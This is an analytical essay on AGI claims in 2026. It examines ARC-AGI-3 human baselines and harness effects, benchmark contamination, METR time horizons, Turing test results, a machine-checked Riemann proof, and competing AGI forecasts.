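The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that for each game, at least two people from a group of about ten completed every level on their first attempt. It doesn't mean that a typical person would score 100%. The foundation revised or dropped games that didn't meet the two-person rule, so the figure reflects how it chose the games as well as how people play.

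ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives detailed results for the 25 public games. The players were members of the public with no special training, and they had one attempt at each game. They finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one of the games solved it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did.

The rule can also let in a game that most people can't solve, a problem that *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed* raised about the previous version of the test, where the human baseline was around 50%. Suppose only one person in ten could solve a particular game. The chance that at least two out of ten testers would solve it is:

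1 − 0.9¹⁰ − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.26

So about a quarter of such games would get through. A machine can do far better than a typical person on a test with many of them and still be far below the limit of what people can do.

The efficiency baseline is the median among people who completed the level, so it excludes everyone who got stuck. When four people finish, ARC Prize uses the third-fastest. On a hard final level, the "median human" may be the slower of the only two people who completed it.

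OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives a better figure for an ordinary person. It estimates from ARC Prize's records of play that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in making its models look good beside people, but the estimate is consistent with the low share of attempts that people finished.

### One model, two harnesses

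On the day Astra launched, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% on the same private games. The difference came from the harness, the software that controls what a model can see, remember and do during a test. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward whatever notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's features for managing Astra's memory, which preserve the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and compress a long history to make room.

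| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two famous scores are the best results on each harness, and they come from different effort settings. When both harnesses use the maximum setting, the gap is nearly as large. Astra scored higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than on the Standard harness with maximum effort, so extra reasoning could not make up for the information it had lost. The adapter runs were also faster and cheaper.

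OpenAI had found the likely reason in July, when it investigated the poor scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness then discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from a record of its moves and brief notes. When the record grew too long, the harness deleted the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

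A person playing the game remembers what they were thinking a moment ago, so in this respect the adapter is closer to the conditions people played under. The Standard harness is like giving someone with severe amnesia a notebook. ARC Prize sensibly keeps it because it puts every company's models on equal terms, and because ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to manage with the notebook. The Next Web therefore objects to comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the private games. The fair comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%, which is still a large improvement.

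Some harnesses provide more than memory. Before the launch, researchers at Duke University built one with a few of the public games in mind. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Much of the skill in the successful game presumably came from the people who built the harness. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test a whole system, including any built-in tools, because that is what people will use. They admit that the same model then seems more intelligent in a better harness, as a person might with a calculator. For general capability, a reasonable rule is to accept any harness not designed for the particular test. Astra's adapter seems to satisfy this, so 99.9% is the better estimate of how well Astra can play these games.

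Astra probably outplays most people on either harness. ARC Prize says the private games are significantly harder for people than the public ones, so an average person would presumably score below 48% on them. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra also averaged about half as many moves per level as the human baseline.

People also see the grid as a coloured picture, while the model receives it as text. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, rather than planning, determines the scores. In one run, its system completed 143 of the 183 public levels, and on those it typically needed 77% as many moves as the baseline. This fits the idea that such systems play well once they understand a level. But a system could misunderstand a level for reasons other than poor perception, and the ARC Prize Foundation replies that a model that failed a game in text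 could solve it in the same format with the right strategy.

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and when it launched ARC-AGI-3 it warned that a top score would not prove that a system is AGI. The test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age (*OpenAI says the AGI era is here*) that the test measures only "a very specific part of AGI", and that there will probably never be a single test for all of it.

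### Leaked questions, faulty questions and half-finished tasks

A model may have seen a test's questions before. Earlier ARC tests gave each colour a number. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, its prompt mentioned neither the name of the test nor this code, but the model's reasoning correctly referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". Gemini 3 had probably learned the code from ARC puzzles in its training data. Even if a model has never seen the private questions, practice on huge numbers of similar puzzles can make them much less novel to it. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 therefore made its private games unlike the public ones.

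Test questions can also be wrong. SWE-bench Verified gives a model real faults in open-source programs and runs automatic checks on its repairs. OpenAI had people screen the problems in 2024 to remove bad ones, leaving 500. In February 2026 it published an audit of 138 that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had checks that reject correct repairs. That is about 82 problems, so a perfect programmer might have lost as much as 16 percentage points. The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, which raises their scores. A model that has memorized the original repair may even pass a faulty check that rejects equally good repairs.

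Scores for long tasks also depend on whether unfinished work earns credit. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. If a test had 100 tasks with ten steps each, one machine could finish 70 tasks and complete no steps of the others, while another could do the first seven steps of every task and finish none. If the examiners give credit for each step, both machines score 70%. If they count only finished tasks, the first scores 70% and the second scores zero. Partial credit helps developers see where a machine gets stuck, but someone who asks for a plane ticket needs the whole booking completed.

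Averages also hide which tasks a system fails, even when every task is complete. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, point out that one system may fail only the hardest tasks while another with the same average fails only trivial ones. They want evaluators to report how success changes with difficulty, and to measure breadth and reliability instead of "intelligence". They also found that users did not always prefer the models with the best ARC scores. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because users can prefer a charming answer to a correct one.

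### How long a task a machine can finish

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reports results as a time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Its researchers collect tasks, mostly in software, and time skilled people doing them. They then run a model on each task several times and fit a curve that relates its success rate to the human time. In a simple form, the curve is:

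P(success) = 1 / [1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵏ]

Here *t* is how long the task takes a skilled person, and *k* controls how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model succeeds half the time, so *h* is its 50% horizon.

To find the horizon at another success rate *p*, one can rearrange the formula:

*t* = *h* × [(1 − *p*) / *p*]^(1/*k*)

Suppose *h* is 60 minutes and *k* is 1. At 80% success, (1 − *p*) / *p* is a quarter, so the horizon is only 15 minutes. At 99% it is about 36 seconds. These figures are invented but close to real ones. METR's 2025 paper reports horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet of about an hour at 50% and about 15 minutes at 80%. Requiring greater reliability shortens the horizon so much because a model's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, and it fails some short tasks while completing some long ones.

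Which success rate matters depends on the use. A programmer who can check a repair in a minute may be happy with a model that succeeds half the time, but nobody would accept that rate from a system that pays salaries. A horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work, so a model with a one-hour horizon might finish an hour-long task in five minutes. The horizon applies to the kinds of tasks in the collection, so a long horizon in software doesn't imply an equally long one for planning a wedding.

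### Passing the Turing test

Turing predicted in 1950 that in about fifty years a machine would pass for human with an average interrogator at least 30% of the time after five minutes of questioning. Brooks's *Three Things That LLMs Have Made Us Rethink* cites a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 exceeded that figure, passing in 41% of games. ELIZA, a 1960s program that swapped "you" and "I", came close to it with 27%. Real people passed in 63%.

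Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a harder version in 2025, in which the interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time and had to decide which was the person. Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its five-minute games, Meta's Llama 3.1 in 56%, and ELIZA in 23%.

This was a clear pass, but few researchers now consider it decisive. The winning models had instructions to play a young, introverted person fond of internet slang. Without those instructions, GPT-4.5 won only 36% of its games. A machine that answers everything quickly and well is easy to identify, so passing depends partly on hiding what it can do. Five minutes of small talk also tests very little of what people know. Brooks adds that ChatGPT has the command of language people once expected from a machine as intelligent as a person, but that this was not the clear sign of intelligence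 they had hoped for. Premise 1 of the sufficiency claim, that mastering language brings the other abilities with it, requires a machine that no interrogator could ever identify, which is a much higher standard than Jones and Bergen tested.

### When to replace a beaten test

Dropping a test after a machine passes it may look like the AI effect, but it may also be a sensible response to learning that the test was a poor proxy, as chess turned out to be. A few questions help to tell these apart:

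- Is there something wrong with the old test besides the fact that a machine passed it?
- Did someone state the new criterion before machines were close to meeting it?
- Do the people we credit with the ability meet the new criterion themselves?

Retiring the five-minute Turing test passes this check. ELIZA's results showed the test's weakness without evidence from newer models, and people who want a longer test or one with practical tasks are asking for things that ordinary adults can do. ARC Prize also does fairly well. It replaces its tests as machines beat them, but it explains what was wrong with the old ones, tries the new ones on the public, and had said in advance what a top score would not prove. Its approach also suggests stopping when nobody can design a new test that ordinary people pass and machines fail.

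When Huang announced that AGI had arrived, Gary Marcus pointed to ten tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had chosen for a bet, agreeing that success at eight or more would be strong evidence of generality. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because he had also helped to write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues. But according to *On Progress Toward AGI*, a forum thread that reposts his comments, he made the bet at the end of 2024, well before Astra and before that definition, so he didn't invent the tasks to exclude Astra. The better objection is that several of the tasks, such as making a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery, are beyond nearly everyone. They may suit a bet, but failing them doesn't show that a machine falls short of a well-educated adult.

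Enthusiasts can change the criterion too, usually by lowering it. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of most economically valuable work, yet when Astra came out, Brockman announced that ARC-AGI-3 was "saturated" and said that, for him personally, AGI was here. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games, so it doesn't test most of that work. If he had a different definition, he should have stated it before the results came in.

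Bakshi, a lawyer, argues that larger models alone can't produce AGI. His paper makes five predictions and, as the check requires of a sceptic, names for each one a family of benchmarks and the result that would prove him wrong.

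## The case for and against general capability in the near term

Most people who expect general capability within a few years rely on trends across many tests. The best-known trend is in METR's time horizon, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated its figures on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Using figures from The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

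A 40-hour horizon that doubled every 3.6 months would grow tenfold in a year, reaching about 400 hours, or ten working weeks, by November 2027. In METR's figures for 2019 to 2025, the doubling time was about seven months, and at that rate the horizon would reach only about 130 hours by the same date. So even a one-year forecast depends heavily on which period's trend it extends.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Scores rose by about 10 points a year between the first two models and about 16 a year between the last two. Epoch dates the faster pace to 2024, so its index shows rapid, steady progress but no new acceleration in 2026.

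METR found a new acceleration when Anthropic let it examine unreleased models and interview staff between August and October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research explained perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that outsiders might have missed this because someone who looks only at released models can still argue that the pace has hardly changed. The unreleased models make that argument much harder.

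Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR also warned that the earlier pace might have been unusually slow, and that the index covers tasks that are easy to check.

Scores on hard tests have also risen very quickly. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 went from below 1% to 62.7% in six months, even on the less favourable harness. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, although Epoch corrected the set in between.

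A program can check the answers on nearly all these tests. Developers can use the same kind of checking to reward models during training, so the models' rapid improvement in mathematics and coding is unsurprising. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, identifies the main question as how far this progress carries over to work where success is harder to measure.

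### A proof that computers checked first

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the most impressive single result. Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery* quotes Brian Conrey, a leading specialist, as saying, "I don't think any human was about to find this." ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic said it did not expect the methods Claude was then using to lead to a proof.

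Levent Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean code. Lean can confirm that every step follows, but someone still has to confirm that the code proves the right statement. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers did both within a day:

- Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.
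- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Several checking programs, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with their own formal proof, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false one.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT also verified the code on his own computer, as Eisenstadt and Metz report in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*. He kept a public log of the checks. According to a Russian news article, *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), the log still listed a repeat check by Lean's own core program as unfinished on 22 November, although the joint statement had already listed that program as a checker. The discrepancy is small because other checkers had already accepted the whole proof.

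No one has to take Alpöge's word for the result, because the code is public and other people have run it. Otherwise there would be reason for suspicion, since he works for Anthropic and announced the result the day after the company's stock market debut.

No one, including Alpöge, yet understands the whole proof. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that he wrote that his own summary of the parts Claude had worked out "might make zero sense". On 4 December, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) called the announcement historic but expected that understanding the proof would be arduous for humans. The institute had not decided whether to award its million-dollar prize. The code has since been cut to about 76,000 lines. Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, credits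 a team of mathematicians with the reduction, while Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, credits Anthropic and Claude.

The mathematician Eugenia Cheng doubts that the result is mathematics at all. The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* quotes her comparing it to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest in the name of mountaineering. She may be right about what mathematicians value in a proof, but the result is enough for anyone who only wants to know whether the hypothesis is true.

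The proof is weaker evidence of general capability than of mathematical ability. Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he understood, and Claude then supplied key steps. Lean also rejects faulty arguments, so a model can propose thousands of them and still end with a correct proof, but no comparable program exists for tasks such as planning a wedding.

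### People who say it is here, or nearly here

Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang both said in September that AGI had arrived. Both have a financial interest in the claim, since Brockman's company sells Astra and Huang's sells the chips that such models run on. They may still be right, but their statements add little to the published results.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, says that AGI hasn't arrived but keeps moving his predicted date closer. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that he put it five to ten years away in December 2025, around 2030 in May 2026, and most recently in 2028 or 2029. His company sells AI models, and he has acknowledged using some urgent language to make governments and the public take AI more seriously. His list of what is missing is more persuasive than his dates because he is admitting weaknesses in his own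 products. The list includes continuous learning from experience, better memory, sounder reasoning and more consistent results.

The best argument that human-level intelligence has already arrived comes from four academics who don't sell AI models. Chen, Belkin and colleagues published it in Nature in February 2026 as a comment titled *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* According to Johnson's article for their university, they look for breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and for real skill within those fields. They drop requirements that no person meets. Nobody knows everything or masters every task, and people have false memories and biases, so they argue that a machine's mistakes shouldn't disqualify it either. They also don't require a body, citing the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised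 speech.

They assess the evidence in three tiers, as one might do with a person:

1. Basic literacy and adequate conversation.
2. Gold-medal performance in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
3. Revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few people ever make.

They concluded that the leading models had already reached the first two. The Riemann proof came nine months later and is at least a candidate for the third, though Claude had help.

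Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes the claim that "we are no longer alone in the space of general intelligence". *Turing cycles* (2026), a critical reply, objects that the argument for this claim slips from discussing general intelligence to using the term AGI, and deals with some issues very quickly. The slip matters here because a machine might have the flexible competence of an individual person, which is what the argument is about, without matching everything people can do collectively.

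The argument from human imperfection is also weaker for a machine that can't learn on the job. A philosopher who can't mend a boiler is still generally intelligent, but partly because she could learn to mend one.

### Twenty hours of driving practice

Elon Musk, who has his own AI company, said that the Riemann proof showed superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied on 22 November that "we still don't have level-5 autonomous driving", meaning a car that can drive itself anywhere a person could. He pointed out that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, while Musk has billions of hours of training data. He added that no robot comes close to doing what an eight-year-old can do without prior training. NDTV (2026) reports one user's objection that the 17-year-old had technically had 17 years of training.

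The reply is a good one. A 17-year-old has been awake for about 100,000 hours. If a machine has a billion hours of driving data, that is 50 million times the teenager's 20 hours of practice, but only 10,000 times the teenager's whole waking life. The teenager also spent very little of that life learning about cars. So LeCun greatly exaggerated the difference, but it is still large.

That difference is in how efficiently machines learn, not in what they can eventually do. A machine that needs 10,000 times as much practice may still become an excellent driver if it can get that practice. Driverless cars already carry paying customers, as another user told LeCun, but only in places and conditions their operators have chosen, which falls short of level 5. Slow learning is a more serious obstacle in jobs where experience is scarce, such as leading a company through a merger.

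LeCun's examples illustrate Moravec's paradox. In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could perform like adults on intelligence tests and at checkers, but it was very hard to give them a one-year-old's skill at perceiving and moving. He suggested that people find perception and movement easy because evolution refined these skills over hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and takes noticeable effort.

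The paradox describes what engineers have found difficult, which has changed over time. Recognising faces used to be difficult, for example. Robots have improved less, and the models that control them tend to be tied to particular hardware, as Fellous and colleagues complained. Anyone who counts physical work as part of general capability therefore has a strong reason to doubt that general capability is close. If physical work is excluded, the main lesson of the paradox is that progress in mathematics predicts little about progress in other areas.

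### Learning on the job and finishing it

A new employee who makes an expensive mistake in March usually won't repeat it in June. A language model's parameters stay fixed while people use it, so it has to rely on notes to avoid repeating a mistake. This limitation is the first item on Hassabis's list, and it applies to office work as much as to robots.

Optimists can reply that a model starts with most of a profession's written knowledge, so it has less to learn than a new employee. Notes may be enough to cover the details of a particular office. Developers also release new models often, and each one could be trained on records of the previous one's work. These replies are weaker for skills that people acquire by practice. METR's comments in Infobae don't settle the question, because it saw no sign of major obstacles to progress over the next 12 months but said it had no confidence in that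 conclusion.

Long tasks are difficult for a different reason, which is that small errors accumulate. If a machine gets each step right with probability *p*, and one uncorrected error ruins the result, its chance of completing *n* steps is:

P(success) = *p*ⁿ

If a machine gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time and a 500-step task less than 1% of the time. These figures assume that the machine never corrects its mistakes. If it catches and repairs nine out of ten, the effective error rate falls to 0.1% a step, and it completes the 500-step task about 61% of the time.

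Language models learned to test their work and try again, and their time horizons kept growing, which weakened an early argument that long tasks were out of reach for them. The remaining objection is that they are unreliable. A model with a time horizon of a working week might still fail about half of the tasks of that length. People make errors too, but they usually know when to ask for help.

### Work without an answer key

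METR's November update included some tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The first result is poor on any comparison, but it would mean more if we knew how many designs by human researchers the same staff would have accepted.

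Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) found something similar in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome.

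Two papers are a small sample, and stronger models have appeared since. The original authors may also have preferred their own approach to the question. A fairer test would mix the agents' papers with papers by human teams and hide who wrote each one. Still, the result fits METR's later one, and both suggest that engineering is now easier for machines than deciding which projects are worth doing.

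Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the same weakness affects forecasts. He compares METR's trend with data from OpenAI and Google about how their own staff use AI, and finds that AI completes far shorter tasks in real research than extrapolations from benchmarks suggest. The length of the tasks that AI completed at OpenAI with an 80% success rate also grew much more slowly between June and October than those extrapolations predicted. He attributes the gap to benchmarks favouring tidy tasks, because a computer must be able to mark the answers.

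Naam's figures are among the best evidence against a rapid arrival of general capability, because they measure real work, which is the right thing to measure. But they don't come from a fixed test. Staff may give a better model messier problems, which would hide some of its improvement, or they may keep giving it small tasks out of habit. Anthropic has not released comparable data, so Naam's figures can't show whether the acceleration METR found at Anthropic extends to messy work.

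### Which objections the revisionism charge applies to

Some of these objections rest on how the machine works, and others name something it can't yet do.

| Objection | What it rests on | How to test it | Open to the revisionism charge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It only predicts the next token | Mechanism | Predicts no particular failure | Yes |
| It only matches patterns and doesn't really reason | Mechanism | Predicts no particular failure unless the critic adds one | Yes |
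| It needs far more practice than a teenager | Missing ability | Give people and machines the same practice | No |
| It can't do an eight-year-old's physical tasks | Missing ability | Give a robot the tasks | No |
| It doesn't learn lastingly from experience | Missing ability | Compare its work in the first and sixth months of a job | No |
| It fails too often on long tasks | Missing ability | Measure the horizon at 99% success | No |
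| It lacks judgment in research | Missing ability | Have experts mark its work without knowing who did it | No |

Someone who objects that a machine "only predicts" has to assume that people do something else. LeCun's argument, by contrast, relies only on the fact that teenagers learn to drive, which driving tests can confirm, and doesn't require a theory of how they learn.

A critic who argues from mechanism can answer the charge with evidence about people, as psychologists do when they compare people's reading times with a model's predictions. The objection about lasting learning is also based on a mechanism, the fixed parameters, but it predicts a failure that anyone can look for.

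Objections about ability may rest on an unfair test, or the critic may choose a new test whenever a machine passes. Such objections can also go out of date. One user told LeCun that he sounded like someone mocking ChatGPT in 2024 for miscounting the letter R in "strawberry". That is a fair warning, though it doesn't show that robots will improve as quickly as ChatGPT's counting did. The objection that a model "only predicts the next token" never goes out of date, because it will be equally true of any later language model, however capable.

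### How the same results support opposite conclusions

People who agree on the test results still disagree about what to expect next. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, trace much of this disagreement to two ideas of intelligence that researchers rarely state. Realists believe intelligence is a single capacity that systems have to different degrees. Pluralists believe there are many separate capacities, each suited to a particular kind of creature and environment, with no common scale. Many researchers are in between.

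A well-known realist definition, by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, adds up how well an agent *π* does in every environment *μ*:

Υ(*π*) = Σ *w*(*μ*) × *V*(*μ*, *π*)

Here *V* is the agent's success in an environment and *w* is how much that environment counts. Suppose there are only two environments, proving theorems and running a household. A machine scores 0.9 on theorems and 0.3 on the household, while a person scores 0.2 and 0.8. If theorems have a weight of 0.7 and the household 0.3, the machine gets 0.72 and the person 0.38. If the weights are swapped, the machine gets 0.48 and the person 0.62. A realist thinks some weights are right, or at least better than others, while a pluralist says the ranking only reflects whoever chose the weights.

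Realists and pluralists therefore interpret the same progress differently. When larger models improve at many tasks at once, realists see one underlying ability growing and treat the remaining failures as engineering problems, whereas pluralists see developers getting better at the tests they chose and treat the failures as signs of a basic mismatch. Oldenburg and colleagues repeat a joke by the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who compared claims of progress towards general intelligence to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

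Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that if every creature that survives is intelligent in its own way, as pluralism implies, the word "intelligent" no longer distinguishes anything. Some pluralists also doubt that a model that gives correct sums is "doing arithmetic" in the human sense, but unless they have evidence about how people do sums, they are open to the charge of revisionism.

More data could settle part of the disagreement, because the two views imply different patterns of improvement. If there is one underlying capacity, models that keep improving at mathematics should also improve at judging research, even if nobody trains them for it. If there are many capacities, judgment should lag until developers find a way to train it separately. METR's November results seem to fit the second view better, but they describe one moment, and judgment would also lag if it were a harder test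 of a single capacity. The sufficiency claim doesn't require realism, because a machine could match people at everything by acquiring many separate skills.

### Forecasts of different things

Published forecasts range from 2027 to the next century. The earliest is from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" at some point in 2027. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

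In July, Metaculus users were forecasting dates for the site's two AGI questions. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. It asked separately about machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and about machines that could fully replace workers in every occupation.

| Forecaster | What has to happen | Physical tasks | Middle forecast | Condition |
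|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures, November 2026 | Companies prefer AI researchers to the best human team | No | 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes four fixed tests | No | August 2028 | None |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Harder tests, including assembling a model car | Yes | October 2032 | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | Beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | No | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | It arrives before 2100 |
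| AI Impacts, 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply | Yes | 2047 | Science continues without major disruption |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Every occupation fully automatable | Yes | 2116 | Science continues without major disruption |

Both forecasts are conditional. The institute's experts gave a median probability of 80% that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree AGI exists. Their median date of 2050 assumes that this happens, so it implies a chance of very roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, that AGI exists by 2050. The AI Futures forecast excludes cases in which governments or companies choose to slow down, so it is partly a forecast of what developers could do without a deliberate slowdown.

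Differences in definition explain a lot of the spread in forecasts. Metaculus's two questions differ by just over four years. The two AI Impacts questions differ by 69 years, although they sound almost the same and were answered by researchers from the same pool. A machine that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, so some of that gap must come from how people react to the wording. Disagreement about a single milestone can be small. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%, while the AI Futures authors put it above.

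Definitions explain only part of the disagreement. The AI Futures forecasters expect automated AI researchers to lead quickly to superintelligence, which would presumably beat 90th-percentile professionals at office work. So they and the institute's median expert disagree by roughly twenty years about what will happen, not just about terms. Timing may account for some of this gap, since the institute surveyed its panel before Astra, the Riemann proof and METR's report on Anthropic. New evidence has moved even the AI Futures forecasts a long way. In August the most bullish of the forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

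Their November update relies heavily on METR's report. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, they estimate that AI speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (2^0.8). That would put the speed-up five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the scenario some of them published in 2025. They also note METR's uncertainty. With an overall speed-up of 1.3, the same calculation gives only about 1.2.

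These forecasts depend on judgment in other ways too. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) used METR's time horizons to forecast an earlier milestone, an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers. In April Kokotajlo cut the horizon he thought necessary from three years to one because a new model impressed him. At the four-month doubling time he assumed, that change alone makes the forecast date about six months earlier. By August, he and his co-authors wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the method had "huge weaknesses", since nobody knows what horizon such an AI would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

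The expert forecasts seem to have been too slow and the AI 2027 scenario too fast, which leaves a wide range between them. The Forecasting Research Institute says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress was about 65% of the pace their scenario predicted, and later raised that estimate to about 75%. The AI Futures forecast will be easier to check, because it will have been wrong if companies still want their human researchers at the end of 2027 and nobody has deliberately slowed down.
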